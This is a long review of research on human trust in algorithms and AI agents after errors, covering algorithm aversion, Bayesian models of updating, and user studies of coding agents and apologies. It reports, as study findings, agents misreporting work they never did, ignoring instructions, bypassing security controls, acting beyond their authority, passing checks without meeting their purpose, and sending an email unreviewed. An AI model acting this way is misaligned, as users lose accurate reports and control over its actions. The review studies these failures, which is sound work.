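The best-known finding in this field comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In five studies, people saw a statistical algorithm make forecasts, saw a human make them, saw both, or saw neither. They then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after the same mistake.

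They called the pattern algorithm aversion. It can be expensive, since the forecaster that people abandon is often the better one. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper from the same group, cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors. (Well-run firms may of course be more likely to use algorithms in the first place.)

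Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* describes a University of Wisconsin experiment in which 160 students had to forecast schedules for hospital operating rooms, a task they knew nothing about. Some believed their adviser was an advanced computer system and others believed it was a human specialist, and at the start they reported equal trust in both. Halfway through 14 trials, the adviser gave them bad advice. Use of the computer's advice then fell from 70% to under 45%, while use of the human's advice fell by only about 5%.

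### Preferring the algorithm

Other experiments, however, have found a preference for algorithmic advice. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make estimates and forecasts, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, and then gave them advice. People moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and among people who made forecasts for a living.

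These results conflict with algorithm aversion less than they seem to, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while the participants most reluctant to use an algorithm in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies had. People may well start out preferring an algorithm and abandon it after seeing it make an error.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In several of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, the alternative was the participant's own judgment, so choosing the algorithm meant giving up control. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) separated distrust of algorithms from reluctance to give up control by asking people how willing they were to hand decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. One experiment involved hiring decisions and the other forecasting, both with real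 money at stake. People delegated too little to both agents, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they delegated more to the AI than to the human. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore probably a wish to keep control of the decision.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure, as Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) note in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. These people may still have trusted the monitor less, because someone too busy to watch the engines may rely on a monitor they have come to doubt.

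### Are people harsher on AI than on human experts?

A more recent pair of experiments compared an AI adviser with a human expert directly. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of an academic paper with that title, describes the design. Participants estimated people's weight in one experiment and scored attractiveness in the other. Their adviser gave several good estimates, then a conspicuously bad one. The researchers measured reliance by the weight that people put on the advice:

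weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 60 kg, hears 80 kg from the adviser and settles on 70 kg, they have moved halfway towards the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. After the error, the average weight people gave the advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. With a 20 kg gap between first guess and advice, people would have moved 9 kg less towards the AI's advice than before the error, and about 7 kg less towards the human's.

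After the error, people relied much less on both advisers, and the drop was about a third larger for the AI. This gap is much smaller than in the Wisconsin experiment, and it appeared only in people's behaviour. Their stated confidence in the advice did not fall significantly further for the AI. The advisers also apologised for the error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error itself.

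Reliance on the AI fell further in the weight task, which has a right answer, than in the attractiveness task, which doesn't. This resembles the finding about easy targets, because people expect a machine to be good at measuring things and react more strongly when it isn't.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) offer a reason for the harsher treatment. Across seven preregistered studies, they found that people avoid algorithms that err because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from their mistakes. They say this assumption is often wrong, and it is wrong for software that developers retrain on its errors. It may be partly right for AI agents, though. A human assistant who has misread one hotel bill will check the next more carefully, but an agent that starts a new session has no record of the earlier bill unless its harness saved one.

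A mistake can hurt a company's reputation less when an algorithm makes it than when a person does. *Sorry, Siri*, an article from the McCombs School of Business, reports ten studies with 2,999 participants on how a company's mistakes affect its reputation. In one, people read about an investment firm that had made a costly error. They rated the firm 4.55 on a scale from 0 to 7 if an algorithm was to blame, and 3.63 if a person was. Participants held the company less responsible for an algorithm's error than for a person's. But they were judging the firm, not deciding whether to follow the algorithm's next recommendation, and someone could excuse the firm and still stop using its software.

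### How far should trust fall?

Calling a loss of trust excessive implies that a smaller loss would have been right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives a way to calculate how large the loss should have been.

Suppose a manager expects the expenses agent to get 90% of claims right. The effect of one failure depends on how much evidence that expectation rests on. If it rests on 20 earlier claims, 18 of them good, a failure makes it 18 out of 21, or 86%. If the manager has only a vague impression, worth about two claims, then the same failure turns 1.8 out of 2 into 1.8 out of 3, or 60%. In general, an expectation m that is worth n cases changes after one failure to:

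m × n / (n + 1)

The table also shows what happens if the agent then gets the next few claims right.

| What the 90% expectation is worth | After one failure | After three more successes | After nine more successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cases | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 5 cases | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| 20 cases | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| 100 cases | 89% | 89% | 90% |

After a visible mistake, a 30-point fall in trust can be reasonable for a new user but would be a large overreaction for someone who has used the system on 100 cases. Both users might have said "90%" before the mistake, and a researcher who records only that number cannot tell how much experience it is based on.

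As the last column shows, when an agent is expected to succeed 90% of the time, it takes nine successes to cancel one failure, however strong or weak that expectation was, because nine successes and one failure make a 90% success rate. For an agent expected to succeed 99% of the time, it takes 99. A careful observer's trust would therefore recover about as slowly as Lee and Moray saw, and recovery should become slower as systems become more dependable.

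The Wisconsin result is harder to judge, because a small change in belief can reverse a student's choice to use the computer's advice. Suppose a student expected the computer to be right 70% of the time, based on the seven trials so far. One failure should lower that to 61%, a much smaller drop than the one in the use of its advice. But a student who expected to be right 65% of the time without help would have had good reason to use the advice at 70% and ignore it at 61%.

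The same arithmetic applies to the human specialist, whom students mostly forgave. Students trusted theSpecialist and the computer equally at first, but their trust in the medical specialist may have been harder to shake because it rested on a lifetime of dealing with professionals, while their trust in the computer rested on very little. Or they may have been unfair to the computer. The published percentages are consistent with either explanation.

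Dietvorst and colleagues' results are better evidence that people make a real mistake, since some participants had seen both the algorithm and the human make forecasts and still turned down the algorithm, which was more accurate. Even if they had come to expect less of the algorithm, they had reason to expect still less of the human. A wish to stay in charge could explain some of those choices, but they still cost money on average.

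### Why an easy error can be worse news

Bayes' rule also suggests why a mistake on an easy task might deserve more weight. Imagine that an agent is either sound or faulty, and that the manager is 90% sure it is sound. The assumed error rates are:

| | Errors on easy tasks | Errors on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sound agent | 1% | 30% |
| Faulty agent | 20% | 50% |

An error on a hard task is only weak evidence that the agent is faulty, because sound and faulty agents both make many such errors. It lowers the chance that the agent is sound from 90% to 84%. An error on an easy task is 20 times more likely from a faulty agent than from a sound one, so it lowers that chance from 90% to 31%. The manager should then expect the agent to complete 56% of hard tasks instead of 68%. Participants in Madhavan and colleagues' study behaved similarly when they stopped believing the aid on difficult trials.

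Someone who sees an agent fail an easy task and concludes that it will fail harder ones is assuming that what is easy for a person is easy for the machine. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of task difficulty showed that this assumption often fails for AI models. An agent that miscounts the receipts in a folder may still apply the travel policy correctly. A manager would do better to check its counting than to assume it can't apply the policy and lose useful help.

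### Measuring the strength of people's expectations

To test whether people overreact to an error, researchers need to know how accurate their expectations were beforehand. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured this with 240 American adults in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Each participant worked through three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant: finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. In each of a task's ten rounds, the participant either answered or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer.

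The AI's answers were scripted. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. (The grammar task asked only whether a sentence was correct, so an assistant that was right 30% of the time did worse than a coin.)

Before each task, participants gave three numbers:

- how likely the AI was to get the next answer right
- what they would think if it then got that answer right
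- what they would think if it got it wrong

Together these reveal the strength of the expectation. Somebody who says 90%, and would drop to 86% after an error, has an expectation worth about 20 cases. Somebody who would drop to 60% has one worth about two. From there, Bayes' rule gives the correct change in belief after every round. If the expectation was worth n cases at the start, the change after round t should be:

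(outcome − current expectation) / (n + t)

Here the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Biswas and colleagues compared these changes with those that participants reported. On average, people's beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have (52%, or 47% to 49% under looser rules for which answers to include).

That is close to the opposite of what algorithm aversion would suggest, but it doesn't settle the matter. The estimate averages reactions to successes and failures, so it could hide a strong reaction to failures if people hardly reacted to successes. The benchmark also depends on how people said they would react to an imaginary error, and if they exaggerated, they would later seem to underreact. Any carelessness in those three numbers would also pull the estimate towards zero, because noise in a predictor makes its effect look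 smaller.

In the same experiment, people let the AI answer more often when they thought it more accurate, and less often when they were confident in themselves. The published estimates imply that someone who had been letting the AI answer 70% of the time would still do so about 58% of the time after their belief in the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%.

### The timing and severity of an error

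In the simple Bayesian model, the order of successes and failures makes no difference. A system that gets 13 images right and one wrong has the same record whether the mistake comes first or last. Freel and colleagues tested whether the order matters to people.

In one study, 364 people recruited online each saw 14 images that an AI had labelled. Some participants played a military operator looking for threats, and others a moderator protecting children on social media. The AI made either no mistakes or one, a false alarm in which it flagged something harmless. The mistake came at the first image, the last, or somewhere in between. A separate group of 117 people had already sorted the candidate images for these false alarms into severe and minor errors. Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire that measured trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

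| When the AI made its mistake | Severe error | Minor error |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Somewhere in between | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| Never | 3.40 | 3.26 |

Minor errors did not measurably lower trust, wherever they came. Severe errors did, and a severe error on the last image lowered it most. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The difference between minor and severe errors counts against a suggestion in earlier research that any noticeable error does about the same damage.

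The effects are modest. The two groups in the bottom row both saw a flawless AI, yet their averages differ by 0.14, which gives an idea of how much the averages vary by chance. Compared with those two groups combined, a severe error at the end lowered the average by about 0.6 of a point, and a severe error at the beginning lowered it by about 0.35. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who saw no mistake, timing and severity each still mattered, but there was weaker evidence that severe errors are especially damaging when they come late (p = 0.08).

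Freel and colleagues also conclude that late, severe errors do more harm in a military setting than on social media, but their data don't really support this. The drop was statistically significant in the military groups and not in the social media groups, but a direct comparison of the two settings found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.58). With 16 groups of about 23 people each, the study may have been too small to detect a real difference, so it doesn't show that the effect is the same in both settings either.

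Freel and colleagues report that earlier studies of robots disagree about when a mistake harms trust most. In one experiment, people lost more trust when a robot failed at the end of a task. In another, severe errors did more damage at the beginning. The timing of the ratings may explain part of the effect in the image study. People who saw the AI get the first image wrong then watched it give 13 correct answers before they rated it, while people who saw it get the last one wrong rated it almost immediately.

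Giving extra weight to a recent error makes sense whenever a system's reliability can change. An AI agent's reliability does change within a single run, since mistakes tend to cluster. A manager who sees the agent misread a receipt at step 12 has good reason to look closely at step 13. The misreading is weaker evidence of how the agent will handle next month's claim, because that will be a fresh run.

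Participants' response to severity is also reasonable, because people have more reason to check a system's work when its failures do more harm. One severe error in 14 images is evidence that severe errors happen, and many participants may have assumed they didn't.

### From one task to another

Users of a general-purpose assistant also have to judge whether a mistake in one task means the assistant will be less reliable in others. Biswas and colleagues found that people carry their expectations from one task to the next. Participants whose belief in the AI was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with expectations three to four points higher. So someone who finished the grammar task thinking the AI was right 40% of the time would begin travel planning with expectations about 12 points lower than someone who finished it at 80%.

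Personality might explain some of this link, because optimistic people give high numbers throughout. People who scored a point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation started each task about eight points more hopeful. But the AI's accuracy in one task also predicted expectations in the next, as long as the analysis left out what participants had come to believe. The researchers randomized the task order, so personality can't explain that effect, and participants must have carried their experience from one task into the next.

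Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because a rational user would start each unrelated task afresh. That seems too strict. The participants believed they were dealing with one assistant, and if a system's abilities tend to rise and fall together, they might reasonably trust it less to plan travel after it fails at grammar. Whether a carry-over of three or four points in ten is too much depends on how closely those abilities are linked, which this experiment can't show because the researchers fixed the accuracies in advance.

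Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how much people's trust distinguishes between a system's different functions. Without it, users may trust an agent too much on a tax rule because it writes fluent emails, or stop giving it work it would do well because it got a calendar entry wrong.

One AI system's mistakes can also reduce trust in unrelated systems. Biswas and colleagues describe work by Richardson and colleagues in which a poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. They also describe an experiment by Manoli and colleagues, whose participants saw one AI behave harmfully and then thought worse of AI systems in general. Participants generalised less to other people when a human had behaved harmfully. Generalising across AI systems seems unreasonable when they have different makers and do different jobs. It makes more sense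 when two products run on the same underlying model, but users often don't know which model a product runs on.

### Mistakes that the experimenter points out

Most of these experiments lasted one short session. The image study took about 14 minutes and paid everyone the same hourly rate, however well they judged the AI, while Biswas and colleagues offered a bonus of up to £3. Nobody's job or savings depended on the outcome. The military operators were members of the public asked to imagine a battlefield. People who use a system every day for a year will form much stronger expectations than anyone can from 14 images, so by the arithmetic above a single error should affect them far less. But they also have more to lose, which could make them rely on the system less after an error.

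A bigger difference from ordinary use is that the researchers pointed out the errors. Participants saw the right answer after every round in Biswas and colleagues' study, and after every image in Freel and colleagues' study. Users of AI agents mostly have to find errors themselves, and they miss many of them.

Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 claims right and the manager notices about half of the failures. The manager sees five bad claims and 95 that look fine. If the manager started out expecting 90% accuracy, gave that expectation the weight of 20 earlier cases, and applied Bayes' rule perfectly to what they saw, they would end up expecting 94% accuracy, higher than the agent's actual 90%. People who overreact to the errors they see might end up with a more accurate estimate than people who react correctly, but only by luck.

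Finally, except for the controllers in Lee and Moray's juice plant, the systems in these experiments only gave answers. A participant who saw a bad forecast could ignore the next one and had nothing to fix.

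## How do people who delegate to agents respond when one fails?

When an agent rewrites the wrong files, the user has to restore them and then decide whether to give it the next task, and on what terms. The evidence on what users decide comes from forum posts, small studies, usage logs and surveys. None of it measures the same people's trust before and after a real failure in their own work.

### What users complain about

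Mittal and colleagues collected Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in eight communities, several of them about coding agents. An AI model labelled the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. Two people checked a sample and found that about 95% of the model's labels were correct, but that it had missed about a third of the failures. The 23 kinds of failure fall into seven groups.

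| Group | Share of failures | Most common kind in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress (15.4%) |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than it should (3.6%) |
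| Exposing information | 2.5% | (only one kind) |
| Passing a check but missing its purpose | 1.9% | (only one kind) |

About a quarter of the complaints concern agents that kept running without making progress or used far more time or money than the task warranted. One user described an agent stuck in a loop that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Over the 18 months, the share of complaints about ignored instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about agents failing to stop or overusing resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models got better at following instructions, users gave them larger tasks, on which agents could waste more time and money.

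A follow-up study of 73 experienced users confirmed that these shares poorly reflect how common each failure is. The kinds of failure that participants had met most often had almost no relation to the kinds that Reddit users reported most (a rank correlation of 0.03). A survey that only asks people how agents have failed them will also miss a lot. Before they saw any examples, only 36 participants described a specific failure of this type, and together they covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said it had happened to them.

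### Serious failures that users expect to miss

Each participant in the follow-up study read short scenarios about five of the 23 kinds of failure. For each one, they said whether they had experienced it, then rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate again. This produced 365 ratings, or 14 to 17 for each kind.

The failures that people rated most serious were generally the ones they thought hardest to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Bypassing a security control had the highest average seriousness rating, 4.2. It was also among the harder failures to notice, along with taking a consequential action without asking and reporting work that the agent had not done. At the low end, people rated asking too many questions at 1.9 and stopping too early at about 2.4.

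These are opinions about seriousness, not measurements of harm. People may also call a failure serious partly because it is hard to notice, since the damage can grow until someone finds it. Either way, users think they are least likely to notice the failures that should change their trust the most. Only five of 17 people said one of their agents had bypassed a security control, but it may have happened to some of the other 12 without their knowledge.

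### Does living through a failure make it seem milder?

People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than people who found it plausible but had never experienced it. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues connect this to a known pattern in risk research, in which people give a danger more weight when they have read about it than when they have experienced it.

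If that is right, failures damage trust less than people predict. But the study recruited frequent users, who rated their use of agents 4.7 out of 5 on average, so anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure was unlikely to take part.

Missing quitters could explain much of the 0.87-point gap, but they would have to be very numerous to explain all of it. The published averages imply that respondents who had experienced a failure rated their willingness to delegate again at about 3.4. In a rough calculation assuming that everyone who quit would have answered 1, quitters would have to make up about 36% of all the people who had experienced a failure to account for the whole gap. If they made up 15%, the gap would shrink to about 0.5.

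There are other reasons to doubt that experience itself makes people more forgiving. People who are happy to delegate a certain kind of work delegate more of it, so they run into more failures. In that case, their willingness came before the failures. The statistical model allowed for some people giving higher ratings throughout, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. People also can't report failures they didn't notice. Someone who catches an unwanted change in time will remember it as a nuisance, while someone who only reads about the same change may imagine it going unnoticed for a month.

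Willingness to delegate again also measures reliance rather than trust. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) reports a less forgiving reaction from participants who judged an assistant's behaviour over a simulated week. When the assistant intervened more or less than the user wanted, trust could be easier to lose than to rebuild, and better behaviour afterwards didn't necessarily restore it. But the participants were imagining the week, so their answers are no better a guide to real behaviour than the scenario ratings.

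### New instructions, more checking and tighter permissions

Mittal and colleagues also asked participants what they had done, or would do, about each failure. The most common long-term change, at 36%, was to the instructions they gave the agent. The choice depended on what had gone wrong. After an agent exceeded its authority, people tended to restrict what it could do without asking. After it misreported its work, or passed a check without achieving its purpose, they tended to inspect its work themselves.

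People who had experienced a failure favoured new instructions and more checking, while people imagining one were more likely to suggest changing permissions. Changing an instruction takes a minute and leaves the agent as useful as before, which may be why it appeals to people with work to finish. But it only works if the agent obeys, and the second most common complaint on Reddit was that agents ignored explicit instructions.

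One participant discarded everything an agent had done and redid the fix by hand. Afterwards, this person spelled out the limits of each task and reviewed every change before saving it, instead of relying on the agent's summary. The participant still rated the failure only "slightly serious" and was "somewhat likely" to delegate again, so ratings like these can fail to reflect a lot of extra work.

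Worse incidents seem to push people towards stronger controls. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 episodes from public reports about the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In 16 of them, the user noticed the problem only after it had done damage, and no report described anyone noticing before the action began. Where reports described what users did next, the users relied less on the agent to follow a rule and more on mechanisms they could inspect. One person added a program that checked every file change by a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent starts) before the change took effect. Another refused to press "Continue" until they knew what the agent would repeat.

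Tighter controls can also protect users less than they expect. One Gemini CLI user had written rules against dangerous commands, and the software listed 14 of them as active. The agent still twice deleted a branch, a separate line of work in a software project. Defects like this accounted for only three of the 30 episodes Yan studied. In 17, the control worked as its developers had built it, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. A user who narrows an agent's permissions may therefore feel safer than they are. Yan chose well-documented incidents and coded them alone, so the counts don't show how common such problems are. Most of the reports also end once the user has found a workaround, so it is unclear whether the new habits lasted.

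### Regretting an action that went well

People can lose trust in an agent even when its work is good. Pochampally and colleagues found this when 20 computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, in the order shown, and gave ratings from 1 to 5 after each one.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
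| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust was lowest and the demand for approval by far the highest for the email. Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission. A milder case came up in the scheduling task, where eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

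Delegation regret is a doubt about the agent's integrity more than its ability, in the terms Mayer and colleagues use for trust between people. The students objected to the agent deciding on its own that the email was ready, so a better-written email would not have helped. The ratings by Mittal's participants are consistent with this. Bypassing a security control put them off future delegation more than other failures did, while they considered stopping too early a minor problem.

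The email is a less clear-cut case because the task was to write *and send* it. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a review. The agent followed its instructions but broke a rule the student had never stated. People often don't know what limits they want on an agent's authority until it crosses one.

Doubts about the agent's ability may also have contributed, since the students rated the email the least successful of the five results. Its success rating was 0.6 points below the next lowest, and its trust rating was 0.7 below. The demand for approval is harder to explain by such doubts, because it was 1.8 points above the next highest.

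Pochampally and colleagues argue that whether an action is irreversible and visible to others matters more than how much is at stake, because the students were relaxed about the assignment check, which had the highest stakes. But in that task the agent only gave advice and left the student to submit the assignment. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

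All the students did the tasks in the same order, which makes it hard to separate the effect of each task from the effect of practice. Their trust was highest when comparing internships, the task right after the one in which the agent sent an email without showing it to them, so their objection to the email did not stop them from trusting the agent's advice. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, by contrast, a low opinion of an AI's accuracy on one task partly carried over to the next. Doubts about an agent's competence may spread between tasks more easily than objections to a particular action.

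None of the students ruled out using the agent in future. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. The emails went to a test account, and the students might have reacted more strongly if a professor had received one.

### What Claude Code users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, using usage logs, which show what people do rather than what they say they would do. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched it on in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does after one message), compared with 5%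 for newer users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. The two figures are consistent with that account, but they don't show that trust grew despite failures. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing information or corrections, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed.

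The rise in automatic approval could also come from people leaving. Suppose 20 of an agent's first 100 users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay and 50 of the other 80 leave, automatic approval doubles from 20% to 40% of sessions without anyone changing their habits. Some users surely did change, but the published curve doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

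Later figures suggest that people check an agent's plans more carefully than its individual actions. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate is partly justified. But despite any failures they had met, 62% of users had at some point turned off the requests or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

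Anthropic published those figures to support a change to its product. On 14 August 2026, it began replacing manual approval with an automated safety check as the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Approval rates after that date are weaker evidence of trust, because many users will have kept the default.

Users often correct coding agents. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

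Delegation rose despite all this correction. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all of the code that users kept grew from under 20% in February to more than half in recent months. Users pushed back about as often in those sessions as in others. New people joined the dataset over that time, so the trend doesn't prove that any individual delegated more. But it does suggest that these programmers usually correct a disappointing result rather than take the work back.

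### Who gives up?

People who stop using an agent also stop appearing in its logs. Baumann and colleagues show how much this could distort their results. An AI model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. If 10% of all sessions had been abandoned and never recorded, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 66. It would be 51 if 30% were missing.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, comes closest to measuring how often people give up. An AI model judged from each transcript how well the user understood the task. A session counted as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, novices abandoned 19% and everyone else 5% to 7%.

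This suggests that the people least able to fix a failing task are also the most likely to abandon it. Some of the difference may come from the method, because a user who gives up after two messages has had little chance to show expertise. Abandoning a session is also different from abandoning the agent, since a user who quits a session may return the next morning, and one whose last session went well may still cancel their subscription.

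Surveys can reach people who don't use agents. In an April 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 59% of developers said they used AI agents at work, up from 31% in its 2025 survey, according to figures that traeai reproduces. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. But the share who used no AI tools also rose, from 14% to 21%. That group could include people who quit after a failure, people who never started, and people whose employers forbid AI tools, and the question did not distinguish between them. The two surveys also had different respondents.

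Distrust has persisted while use has grown. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools of any kind rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. In a smaller survey that Stack Overflow (2026) published in March, lack of trust in the results was the most common barrier to learning with AI, reported by 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users. Experience may have reassured daily users, or people who trust AI less may use it less often.

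Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the latest of the large annual surveys, drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Its results are hard to compare with those of earlier years because it asked about AI tools and agents together, and about work in general instead of software development. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part, mostly after hearing of the survey through Stack Overflow's site and mailing list, so they may not represent developers as a whole.

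### Less trust, or trust on different terms?

*The Delegation Contract*, a consumer survey by Blackbox, includes the most direct question about whether people would stop using an agent after it fails. Blackbox asked 1,050 people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan to imagine that an agent had booked a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date.

| What they would do next | Share |
|---|---|
| Keep using the agent, but not for anything financial | 55% |
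| Keep using it for everything, and treat the mistake as their own | 31% |
| Stop using it entirely | 14% |

Blackbox concludes that trust adjusts after a mistake instead of collapsing. The survey can't fully support that, because respondents were predicting how they would react to an imaginary booking. The published answers also don't include "I would keep using it for everything but check more carefully", which is what many of Mittal's participants had done. What people say about approval can also differ widely from what they do. In the same survey, 77% wanted a human to approve an agent's actions in advance, whereas many Claude Code users have turned such requests off. These groups have little in common, though, since the survey respondents were consumers thinking about their money and Claude Code users are mostly programmers who can undo a bad edit.

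After a failure, people who keep using agents seem to change how they delegate more than they reduce delegation overall. The students' trust recovered as soon as the agent went back to giving advice. Experienced users matched their remedies to the type of failure, mostly by writing clearer instructions and checking more of the work. The evidence that people narrow agents' permissions is weaker. It comes mainly from people imagining failures and from a few who had suffered serious ones, while the logs show many users granting more freedom over time. These users may also be restricting a few dangerous actions, but overall approval rates would not show this.

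People who stop using agents after a failure may well trust them less for every kind of task, but nobody has counted these people. If they are mostly novices, as the abandoned sessions suggest, studies of experienced users will overstate how forgiving people in general are.

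## What restores trust, and what keeps it in line with reliability?

After a failure, an agent's next message can influence whether the user delegates to it again. The agent can apologise, explain, promise to do better, deny responsibility or put the mistake right. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives examples of what a robot might say after a delivery goes wrong:

| Response | Example |
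|---|---|
| Explanation | "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery" |
| Apology with a promise | "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again" |
| Denial | "The problem was with the room info given to me" |

These responses overlap in practice. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility, an offer to repair the damage, a promise and a request for forgiveness. Experiments on "apologies" may therefore test different messages, which probably explains some of the disagreement in their results.

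### Apologies and explanations

Some of the most direct evidence on reliance comes from the experiments in which an AI adviser or a human expert gave one conspicuously bad estimate. In OwnYourAI's summary, the adviser then responded in one of four ways:

- It did nothing.
- It apologised for the imperfect recommendation.
- It apologised and blamed its own limits, for example by explaining that the tool did not yet support certain features of the image.
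- It apologised and blamed something external, such as the information fed into the AI, which had not included similar images.

A simple apology from the AI did not measurably restore people's reliance on its advice or their confidence in it. Adding a reason restored some reliance when people estimated weight but not when they scored attractiveness. In the weight task, blaming something external worked better than blaming the AI's own limits.

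Other researchers disagree about whether an agent should take the blame. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot regained the most trust by blaming external factors. But in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a small online study of 37 people, participants found agents more intelligent and likeable when they accepted blame than when they shifted it to others. Both results could be right, because people may like an agent for owning up and still hesitate to follow its next estimate.

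TU Dortmund describes an experiment with 261 chatbot users in which human-like responses and technical explanations restored stated trust about equally after a simulated failure. However, people were more likely to keep using the chatbot after a technical explanation.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) had 162 people compare routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. Participants had no clear preference when the chatbot had made something up. This gives designers little guidance on how an agent should apologize for falsely reporting that it completed work, which is among users' most common complaints.

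Denial is risky. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews research on robots, it sometimes does worse than no response at all.

### An error or a choice?

People also care whether the harm came from a mistake or a decision. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, had 44 students carry out two simulated military missions. A virtual partner, either a robot or a human soldier, was supposed to guide them around explosives, but in each mission one went off a few metres ahead. In one mission the partner explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

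The students rated their partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence and integrity, the three characteristics that Mayer and colleagues identified.

| Rating and explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, weak sensor | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, deliberate choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, weak sensor | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
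| Benevolence, deliberate choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, weak sensor | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, deliberate choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

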